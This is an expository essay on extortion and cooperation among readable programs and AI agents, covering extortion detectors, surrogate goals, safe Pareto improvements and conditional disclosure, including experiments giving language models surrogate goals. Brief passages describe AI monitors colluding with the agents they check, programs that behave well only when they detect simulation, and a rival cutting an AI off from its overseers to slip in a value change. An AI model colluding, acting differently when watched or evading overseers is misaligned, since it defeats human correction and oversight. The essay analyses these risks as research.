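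Two readable agents could settle a game of Chicken by a random draw, without trusting anyone to toss a coin. Each player submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first player fights and the second gives way. Otherwise, they do the reverse. A player who picks her number at random makes both results equally likely, whatever the other submits. Kalai and colleagues suggest replacing the envelope with a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which until the player reveals the factors.

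But the players still have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where nothing happens unless both sign the same one. If the players can talk first, they will probably agree. A threatener and a target can also talk, but if they switch from one equilibrium to another, one player loses whatever the other gains.

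A forum post, *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, considers the same problem from the programmer's side. When two programs reason about each other, several predictions may be self-fulfilling, so the post proposes giving each program a ranked list of permissible outcomes. This helps two conditional cooperators because both their lists put mutual cooperation above mutual defection. A threatener's list would conflict with her target's, since hers would put being paid at the top and the target's would put it near the bottom.

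### Which outcome agents reach

The best evidence that mutual readability helps agents cooperate comes from experiments by Duclaux and colleagues. They used eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranging from ones that always cooperate or always defect to ones that search for proofs or simulate their opponent. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got −1.

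When programs could read each other fully, there were three groups of equilibria. Everybody cooperated in the first group and defected in the second. The third contained a single equilibrium, in which both sides cooperated 61% of the time and earned an average of 1.5 each. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation.

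They also varied how much the programs could see. Transparency was the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed. Caution was how confident a program had to be, before cooperating, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. At 80% caution and 47% transparency, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48% transparency, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At 50% caution, 14% transparency was enough, or 7% if the information was about the opponent's code rather than its behaviour. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

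These effects are large, but the game has no separate threat move. Duclaux and colleagues also consider this cooperation dangerous, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work could collude in the same way.

The results are less encouraging when agents have to learn their programs. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) studied pairs of learners that could each predict how the other would play against it. To keep them from predicting each other endlessly, each had to act without predicting the other at least one time in a thousand. The learners adjusted after each of 1,000 games.

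In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learners that treated the opponent as fixed always ended up defecting, even though they could predict each other. Starting them close to conditional cooperation only delayed this. Against a partner that usually copies what it predicts, unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher than conditional cooperation because it avoids occasional rounds of retaliation. The learners therefore stopped basing their moves on their predictions, and defecting then raised a learner's score.

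Learners that also accounted for how their own play would change the opponent's next adjustment did cooperate, averaging about 29 out of the 30 available from mutual cooperation. Transparency therefore led to cooperation only when the learners accounted for their influence on each other.

Results were worse in Chicken, which resembles extortion more closely because each side prefers a different stable outcome. In Hutter's version, each player gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, she gets 0 and the other gets 40. When learners treated the opponent as fixed, one ended up always swerving and the other always going straight, so their payoffs averaged 20.

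Learners that considered their influence on the opponent tried to force it to swerve. The most successful ones assumed the opponent would make moderately large adjustments. They averaged 33 against learners that assumed small adjustments and 39 against learners that assumed very large ones, but only 21 against each other. When some versions that used a simplified calculation and assumed large adjustments played each other, both went straight because each expected the other to swerve. Hutter concludes that transparency provides little benefit in Chicken.

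### Extortionists and conditional cooperators compared

An extortionist and a conditional cooperator can use almost the same code. Each rewards the other player for doing one thing and punishes it for doing anything else. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. A player could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time with a partner that always cooperates, and always defects against anyone else. She then averages 3.6 and her partner averages 1.2, more than the 1 it would get by refusing. If her program instead always cooperated with such a partner, both players would get 3. Either arrangement can be a program equilibrium.

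The greedy program does badly against a copy of itself. Each waits for the other to cooperate fully, so both defect and get 1, whereas two fair programs get 3 each. The strategies Press and Dyson discovered for forcing an outcome in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have the same weakness. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze tested one that holds its opponent's average payoff at 2. It beat Pavlov, which repeats a move that did well and changes one that didn't, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov gets 3 against itself and the coercive strategy gets only 2, so Pavlov took over the population from every starting point they tried.

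Coercive players would not have this weakness if they could recognise each other. Adami and Hintze gave them a tag so that they could cooperate among themselves and coerce everyone else. If they made up more than 20% of the population at the start, they could drive out players who always defect. If the defectors could also recognise and cooperate with each other, the coercive players needed more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, because others can imitate the tag or learn to recognise their own kind.

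Readable code lets both sides recognise each other from the start, so coercive players never have a period in which only they can recognise their opponents. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies, which forgive defection, do well even without recognition. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies resisted replacement by others and could displace any uncooperative strategy of Press and Dyson's type.

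The same reasoning applies to the threat example without trade. Suppose some threateners read their targets and threaten only those who would pay, while the rest threaten everyone. Both kinds gain 40 from a target that pays. Threateners who read get 0 from a target that would refuse, while the others lose 20. If threateners copy whoever earns more, indiscriminate threats become rarer as long as some targets refuse.

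As before, refusing is better than paying when fewer than 80% of threateners are indiscriminate. Once their share falls below that, both changes reinforce each other and extortion dies out. But if every target pays, both kinds of threatener earn the same, and nothing makes the indiscriminate ones rarer. Readability therefore helps targets that refuse if they face many threateners who learn from results over a long period, but not in a single encounter with a powerful agent that has already bound itself.

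### Extortion and deterrence

A detector that punishes threateners is itself making a threat. It announces that it will refuse to trade with anyone who threatens it, although refusing lowers its payoff by 10 and it would otherwise trade. A second detector would refuse to trade with the first if it counted as extortion every conditional harm that also lowers the payoff of the agent inflicting it.

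The detector could instead distinguish deterrence from extortion by checking what happens to someone who does nothing. An agent that leaves the detector alone loses nothing from the detector's policy, and even a threatener that the detector refuses to trade with is no worse off than if the two had never met.

This works only if the two sides agree on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a company's agent draws power from a line it shares with a neighbour, and the neighbour's agent says it will cut the line unless the company stops. The neighbour is defending its property if it owns the line, but extorting the company if the company has a right to the power. The detector can't tell which is true by analysing code, so its owner has to provide a record of who is entitled to what and a way to resolve disputes.

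### What the target can prove

The detector has to establish that a program would not do harm if it made no demands. This can be hard if the program's behaviour depends on a search for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that such a search fails may require a longer proof than the search allows.

The argument uses a program that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that it will itself defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proved statement would be false. This can't happen because the proof system proves only true statements, so the search fails and the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same length, this one would too. That proof would also establish that the program defects, so the search would have found it. Therefore, some failed searches have no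 proof of failure that short.

If a threatener's program does harm only when its search finds something, a detector with the same search limit may be unable to prove the program harmless, even if that search always fails. Giving the detector a higher limit may solve this, but two agents that check each other can't both have the higher limit. Duclaux and colleagues couldn't decide two of the matches between their eight programs for this reason. All populations in their simulations reached full cooperation under one assumption about those matches, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption.

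The designer has to choose what the program does when its detector can't tell whether the other side is an extortionist. If the program refuses, it will sometimes turn down an honest offer or ignore a real warning. If it gives in, extortionists will write programs that are hard to analyse.

### Disguised code and delegates

A threatener can also write code to evade the detector. For example, she might write a maintenance routine that damages the target's systems every Friday, then demand 40 to switch it off. The routine would run even if she demanded nothing, so the detector would classify her demand as an offer. Catching this would require determining why she wrote the routine.

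Her program could also behave well whenever it notices that the target is only simulating it. Cooper and colleagues describe programs that make this harder to notice. The programs share a sequence of random numbers, and each uses it to decide how many rounds of simulation to run. A program that simulates another passes on a shortened sequence. The simulated program can't tell how many rounds come after its own, and so can't tell whether its decision is the real one. This design doesn't stop a threatener from showing the target one program and running another.

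Many agents will act through delegates, which can help conditional cooperators. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other side does, and if both sides do it, they cooperate. This works only if the lawyers know each other's types.

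An extortionist can split her threat between delegates, so that one program makes the demand but can't do any harm, and another does the harm but never asks for anything. A detector that reads each program separately will find no threat in either. It has to treat all the programs that one owner controls as a single agent, and refuse to trade with the owner, not just the delegate. If it can't find out who a delegate works for, it shouldn't meet the delegate's demands.

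### Who punishes, and whom

A threatener who threatens only those who would pay leaves the detector alone and goes on extorting others. The detector could refuse to trade with any program that would threaten a target that always pays. But each side would then lose 10, and she collects 40 from each victim, so she would have to lose at least five trading partners before one such payment became unprofitable. Each partner would rather let the others do the refusing, so the owners of readable agents may have to agree in advance to refuse trade together. If she can read that their agents will refuse, she has a reason not to extort anyone, and none of them has to give up any trade.

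With more than two agents, it can also be hard to tell who deserves punishment. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If both cooperate, all three players get 6. If player 2 defects, player 1's punishment still leaves it with 8. Player 2's payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 also stops cooperating.

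Suppose player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect. Player 3 may have defected first, or it may be punishing player 2. Player 1 could simulate both, but with Oesterheld's earlier method each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the process might never end. The shared random numbers solve this too, because they let player 1 reconstruct the earlier rounds and see who defected first. Detectors that punish each other's enemies would need a similar record, or they might punish the agents enforcing the rule.

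### Different definitions of extortion

Agents that want to cooperate can fail to do so if their programs check whether their texts match, because their owners may have written slightly different programs. Programs that look at each other's behaviour instead can avoid this problem. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that any two of four such designs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three of the designs search for proofs, and one simulates its opponent.

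PrudentBot, one of the designs, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner would cooperate with it and would probably defect against a program that always defects. The probability it requires must leave some tolerance. If the simulating program cooperates outright 5% of the time, it has a 95% chance of defecting against a program that always defects. The two then cooperate if PrudentBot requires a 90% chance of defection, but PrudentBot defects if it requires 99%.

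These programs all aim at mutual cooperation. Programs that detect extortion may have no such shared aim, and like Kokotajlo's two AIs with different ideas of bullying, they may punish each other. If each tries to punish harder than the other, no pair of punishments satisfies both rules. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of contradiction with two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, and avoid it by making each commitment respond to the text of the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. This guarantees that the agents' rules produce an outcome, but the agents may still punish each other.

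When two agents disagree about what counts as extortion and punish each other, their losses depend on the punishment. If each only refuses to trade, each loses 10. If each instead does 50 of harm to the other and loses 20 in doing so, each loses 70. The harsher punishment adds no deterrence against a threatener who reads the detector before she commits, because refusing her demand already makes the threat unprofitable. So a designer who isn't sure that other agents share her definition of extortion should have the detector refuse demands and withhold trade, but not retaliate.

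## Reducing the harm when a threat is carried out

Even an agent with a sensible rule for answering threats may refuse a threatener who then carries out the threat. Its owner can limit the damage by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In Baumann's example, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

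### How a surrogate goal works

Take the threatener who demands 40 and can do 50 of harm at a cost to herself of 20, and suppose the agent concedes 60% of the time. The owner adds a surrogate goal as follows:

1. The owner picks an act that costs the threatener as much as the real threat but hurts nobody, such as burning 20 of her own money.
2. The owner makes the agent as likely to concede to a threat of burning 20 as to the real threat.
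3. The owner lets the threatener verify this.

| What happens | Threatener | Owner, if the threat is real harm | Owner, if the threat is burning money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent concedes (60%) | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| The agent refuses and she carries out the threat (40%) | −20 | −50 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | −44 | −24 |

The threatener gains 16 on average with either threat. The owner still pays as often as before, but a refusal no longer leads to harm.

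So far she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money over making the real threat. The owner can give her one by making the agent respond to a threat to burn 19 the same way it responds to the real threat, which raises her average gain to 16.4. The agent could instead concede slightly less often to real threats, but as *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* points out, this also changes how the agent treats threateners who overlook the surrogate goal.

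Unlike a policy of never conceding, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off, so she has no reason to punish the owner for adopting it. The owner also doesn't need to estimate how likely threats are, which would be necessary if the owner offered the threatener a fixed sum to go away.

A surrogate goal helps most when the agent sometimes refuses to give in and the threatener reads the agent before choosing what to threaten. It doesn't help an agent that always gives in, because nobody carries out threats against such an agent. It also adds little for an agent that never gives in, because threateners who read that agent's rule and can still back out will leave it alone, and those who don't read it won't know about the surrogate goal.

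### Proving that the goal is real

An owner could announce a surrogate goal but secretly have the agent ignore threats to burn money. If the threatener thinks there is a 10% chance of this, she expects the agent to concede to such a threat only 54% of the time, and she prefers it to the real threat only if she has to burn about 12 or less. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating threateners for this kind of doubt by letting them make a cheaper threat. But if the goal is genuine, this raises her average gain from 16 to 19.2, which makes extortion more attractive.

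A threatener can't tell whether an agent has a surrogate goal by watching its behavior, because a good surrogate goal has no effect until somebody makes a threat. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the agent could make the goal credible by spending resources on it, but this would waste them. A better solution is to make the agent's goals transparent.

Readability helps the target here, because a threatener who can read the agent's code or run a faithful copy can check that threats to burn money work as well as real ones. She also has to check that the owner can't overrule the agent, since an owner who doesn't mind burnt money would cancel the payment.

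### Costs that only the threatener knows

The threatener may know better than the owner how much she would lose by carrying out each threat. Spreading rumours about a business, for example, might damage her own reputation. In the model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), she threatens the surrogate goal only if she would lose less by carrying out that threat than by doing the real harm. The owner's average benefit from the surrogate goal is p·T·P, where p is the probability that the threatener carries out a threat, T is the real harm, and P is the probability that she would lose less by carrying out the surrogate threat.

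However, if the threatener loses less by carrying out the surrogate threat than the original one, she also bargains from a stronger position. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the target's payment rises by half of that difference.

Suppose the real harm would cost her anywhere from 10 to 30, with every value equally likely, and she carries out one threat in ten. For a harm of 50 and a fully credible threat, the averages are:

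| Sum she has to burn | Threateners who switch | Harm avoided | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 90% | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 5 |

The owner does best by setting the sum at 20, even though half of all threateners will still threaten real harm. Setting it at 10 would deflect every threat, but the extra payments would cancel out the benefit. If the harm were 500, the owner would avoid ten times as much harm for the same extra payment, and 10 would be the better choice. Baumann concludes that the owner can't both deflect nearly all threats and keep the bargaining loss as small as she likes, but that a surrogate goal may still be worthwhile when the harm is large.

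### Choosing the surrogate

A threatener who wants to put as much pressure as possible on the agent might threaten both the real goal and the surrogate goal. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If the agent minds larger spheres more, a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to create a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. A surrogate goal based on burnt money has the same advantage.

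The threatener must also lose as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as she appears to. If the agent can't tell real banknotes from forged ones, she can threaten to burn a pile of forgeries. She loses almost nothing if the agent refuses, so even a small chance of payment makes the threat profitable.

A surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent from its work. The owner could make the goal dormant, so that the agent minds burnt money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat. But the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

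Surrogate goals can also fail when several people care about the same thing. If Alice and her relatives each choose a different surrogate goal, a threatener may still prefer to threaten Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. They could share a surrogate goal, but people who share only some of their concerns would then face threats originally meant for others.

Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objects that the new goals are unstable. An agent that really minds platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats to create them, either by adopting another surrogate goal or by deleting this one. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't have to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously.

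### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals* reports the first experiments with surrogate goals. Each of its 101 scenarios contains a real threat and a matching surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. If he refuses, the company threatens to pay to spread rumours about his restaurant in the real version, and to burn the same sum in the surrogate version.

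The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the matching real ones.
- A three-step program asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into the matching real one, and then asked it to respond to the translation.
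- A variant of the three-step program used a copy of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned to translate.

The three steps ran in separate conversations, so the model's context did not include the surrogate threat when the model decided whether to concede. Otherwise the model might have refused more often because nobody would get hurt.

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often the modified model conceded to the surrogate threat with how often the original model conceded to the real one. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but the model could stop money from burning. An agent that took its surrogate goal too far might, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes.

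| Method | Match with the original responses to real threats | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model couldn't reason before answering |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Three-step program | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step program with the fine-tuned translator also matched the original responses better than the prompt did. The ranking was the same for each language model, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the three-step program gave usable results for only 55 scenarios.

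Fine-tuning and the three-step program barely changed how models responded to real threats, and had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. The prompt changed responses to real threats and made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some of the tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not drop with the prompt, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

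The researchers favour the three-step program because it has the fewest side effects. It may also be easier to verify, since a threatener can read the code that replaces one threat with the other and test each step separately.

No threatener took part in the experiments, so they show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless kind. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The models were also limited to conceding or refusing, whereas a real business might answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

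### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define it for owners who delegate a game to representatives. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play game G as they think best, and let uᵢ be owner i's payoff. Instructing them to play a different game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement if, with certainty,

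uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every owner i

The owners don't need to predict what their representatives would do, which helps because, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) notes, predicting which equilibrium players will reach is an unsolved problem and may be unsolvable.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions send an army, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The structure of the game stays the same, so the commissions should make the same demands as before. If both demand the desert, the result is now a harmless dispute.

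This assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed leader. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) covers the related problem of choosing which game other people will play.

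Oesterheld points out a gap in the argument for such improvements. Both countries do better than if their commissions had played the original game, but one of them might do better still by giving its commission completely different instructions, such as to always demand the desert.

### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) try to show when players would choose a safe Pareto improvement for themselves. In their program games, each player picks the program she expects to do best. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time.

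| What they choose | First assistant's payoff | Second assistant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each side thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to anyone who always insists on their favourite meeting slot. Giving way earns 1, while insisting earns 3 if it works and 0 if it fails, so insisting is better when its chance of success is above a third. Both sides therefore insist, and the meeting never happens.

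A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, its default, and adds these steps:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome wastes something and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

If both programs propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, each side gets 1 instead of 0 without lowering its original demand. Countries could use the same method to replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have.

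DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation, provided she is sure that others won't punish her for it. If the other side doesn't renegotiate or makes a different proposal, the outcome is the same as without renegotiation. If the proposals match, both sides do at least as well as before.

However, the two sides may propose different improvements, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that they can't improve on for both sides at once.

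Under certain assumptions, this guarantees each player at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, she gets at least 1, the same as she would get by giving in completely.

A player can safely offer this much because it doesn't reward the other side for holding out. The second assistant gains nothing by rejecting slot 1, which is worth 1 to it, as long as the first offers it nothing worth more. If the first also offered to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each side on average, the second would have a reason to reject slot 1.

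The proof assumes that the players can read each other's programs exactly, know all the payoffs, and submit their programs at the same time. Each must also be sure that the other won't respond to a more generous set of offers by withdrawing some of its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents might rely on cruder information, for example by bargaining harder against anyone who renegotiates at all. It also reports a flaw in the published program. Because the program offers the guaranteed outcome to any program of the same general type, a rival has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the researchers have not yet confirmed it formally.

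The guarantee is less reassuring for a target of extortion. In the threat example, the efficient outcomes range from no threat (0 for each) to payment in full (40 for the threatener and −40 for the target). If the threatener always threatens and the target always refuses, the threatener ends with −20 and the target with −50 without renegotiation. The guarantee raises the threatener's payoff to at least 0 but the target's only to at least −40. It would help the target much more if the harm were 400.

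Reducing the harm also weakens deterrence if it reduces the threatener's own loss. A threatener who loses 20 after a refusal needs the target to concede more than a third of the time to profit, but one who loses nothing profits on average from any chance that the target concedes. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result doesn't prevent this, because it takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. A target should therefore accept only improvements that leave the threatener's loss intact, as a surrogate goal does if the threatener still has to burn 20 after a refusal.

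### Adopting the surrogate goal first

Surrogate goals also tempt owners to have their agents refuse every threat to burn money, since carrying out such a threat doesn't harm the owner. But a threatener who read this policy would go back to threatening real harm, to which the agent still concedes 60% of the time. If owners instead made their agents tougher against both kinds of threat, threateners would have a reason to commit to ignoring surrogate goals.

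The threatener therefore wants to know that the agent concedes as often as it would have without the surrogate goal. She can learn from the agent's rule how often it concedes now, but not how the owner arrived at that rate. An owner who has relied on surrogate goals for years may have kept choosing tougher agents without noticing. Oesterheld, whom the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, accepts that it would be a problem if expecting to use a surrogate goal later changed many of his decisions, such as how to train his AI systems.

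The Center's agenda sets out two standards for an agent's demands. Participation independence requires the demands to be the same as if the other side had refused to take part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence, which is stricter, also requires them to be the same as if the agent had known about the refusal before setting them. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everybody meets the weaker standard, but it fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side wouldn't take part.

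If the stricter standard is necessary, it matters whether the owner adopts the surrogate goal or fixes the rule first. An agent that already has the surrogate goal minds a burnt 20 as much as the real harm, so it has no reason to choose a tougher rule. If the owner fixes the rule first, knowing that any harm will fall on the surrogate goal, no one making the choice loses anything by refusing. Researchers haven't settled which standard is needed, but an owner who adopts the surrogate goal first can meet either.

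Baumann gives another reason for this order. Threateners may punish an owner for binding an agent never to give in to threats, and if the surrogate goal is already in place, they can direct the punishment at the surrogate goal instead. An owner who wants to publish a refusal rule before any threatener appears should therefore settle the surrogate goal first.

Developers can also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. But a rival could then try to cut the AI off from its overseers and pass off a different value change as a surrogate goal, so the developer would have to define the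 exception narrowly.

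## Deciding what to reveal, to whom and when

An agent's owner wants threateners to know that the agent refuses extortion and has a surrogate goal, but not how much it would pay in a trade. If the owner reveals nothing about how the agent works, others can't make their behaviour depend on its code, so conditional cooperation is lost too, as Oesterheld points out on AXRP. But cooperation may not require full disclosure. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs sometimes reached full cooperation when they had about half of the possible information about each other.

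### Proving a property of a hidden rule

Publishing a rule can reveal the private figures behind it. Suppose a seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to value her product at any amount from 0 to 100, and sets the most profitable price. That price is halfway between her cost and 100, so a buyer who sees a price of 70 can infer that her cost is 40. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how she can commit to a rule, prove facts about it and later prove that she followed it, all without publishing it.

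In the simplest example, the seller writes her hidden price in binary and commits to it one digit at a time. Everyone knows a large prime q and two numbers, g and h. For each digit, she picks a secret exponent ρ and sends the remainder of g^ρ divided by q if the digit is 0, or of h^ρ divided by q if it is 1.

Take q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. If the seller sends 9, the digit could be 0 with a secret exponent of 5, since 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, or 1 with an exponent of 2, since 3² = 9. The buyer can't tell which. With numbers this small, the seller could find both exponents and change her mind later, but nobody knows a feasible way to do that when q is large enough.

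The buyer then states his valuation. If the price is higher, the seller sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer of this without revealing anything else. Canetti and colleagues note that a smartwatch could do the calculations.

An agent could use the same method to keep its trading limits secret while proving that it refuses every threat. The threatener would have no figures to tailor a demand to, and no code to search for inputs that make the agent give way.

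However, the proof covers only an exact formal statement, and "never pays under threat" is not exact until someone defines a threat. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also point out that no general method can verify how an arbitrary program behaves. The owner can avoid this problem by choosing a program simple enough to verify. If the agent decides from forms, the owner can prove that it refuses whenever a form is marked as a threat, but not that it will mark every threat as one.

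"Cooperates with cooperators" is harder to prove, because the agent has to recognise cooperators among programs that other people wrote. Lin and colleagues instead have language models read the other program's code. This copes with differences in how people write code, but it gives the agent a judgement that may be wrong rather than a proof.

An agent may be safer if it cannot prove its concession threshold. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies people dealing with someone who would use their private information to leave them with as little as they would accept. It finds that these people can be worse off when they are able to prove that information.

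This can happen to the targets whose harm was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. When they couldn't prove the harm, the threatener demanded 40 and they lost 32 on average. If they can prove it, she may assume that anyone who stays silent faces a harm of 100, and demand 100. A target then loses the full amount of its harm, whether it stays silent and refuses or proves the harm and pays, so the average loss rises to 50.

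### Disclosing only to those who can't exploit it

Sometimes an agent can't prove what a partner needs to know without also revealing a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

A country and its neighbour both want a territory worth 100. The neighbour proposes a division, and the country accepts it or goes to war, which costs each side 10. The country wins 60% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 50 to a strong country and 20 to a weak one. The neighbour thinks there is a 55% chance that the army is strong. Its best offer is to give the country 20, which a weak country accepts and a strong one rejects.

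A strong country could avoid war by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also learn where its defences are vulnerable. A neighbour that made a surprise attack there would gain 5, and the country would lose 20. Without an inspection, the neighbour would have to guess between two places and would lose 15 if it guessed wrong, so it wouldn't attack.

| What a strong country does | Country | Neighbour |
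|---|---|---|
| Hides everything and fights | 50 | 30 |
| Lets inspectors in unconditionally | 30 | 55 |
| Lets them in only if the neighbour is bound to offer a fair share and not attack | 60 | 40 |

Here a fair share means one equal to the country's chance of winning. A weak country also gains, because it gets 30 instead of 20. The neighbour earns less from a weak country than before, but its overall average rises from 52.5 to 53.5.

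In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player submits a device that reads the other devices, then decides which players to share information with and what to do. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all share their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others share information only among themselves and punish her.

They prove that players can reach an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and each player expects at least as much from it as she could secure against punishers who pool their information and hide it from her. These outcomes include every efficient one that meets the second condition. Without verified disclosure, an outcome would also have to give nobody a reason to lie. That would rule out the fair division above, because a weak country would claim to be strong. As with Tennenholtz's theorem, the stable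 outcomes can include ones that favour an extortionist.

The paper's earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), shows when an agent doesn't need to attach conditions to what it reveals. If the country could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so whenever it was strong, and the neighbour would take silence as a sign of weakness. An owner should therefore first try to separate what partners need to know from what a threatener could use. This may be impossible in a neural network whose parts aren't clearly separate.

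DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that doesn't require everyone to submit identical code. Like Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, it usually simulates the others. It does this to check that they would disclose and keep to the plan, but with a small probability ε it discloses unconditionally. If the highest possible payoff is u, a player who submits a different program gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) on average. With ε at 1% and u at 100, that is about 2.

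The risk in each encounter is small, but at that rate a threatener who can start 69 separate encounters has an even chance of learning the secret, and the agent can't take it back. The program is therefore better suited to information that soon goes out of date than to a permanent threshold.

Reading a program can also reveal any secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box where they can inspect each other fully but report only their decisions. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. This protects against tailored threats and stops a threatener's copy from taking away a list of inputs that work.

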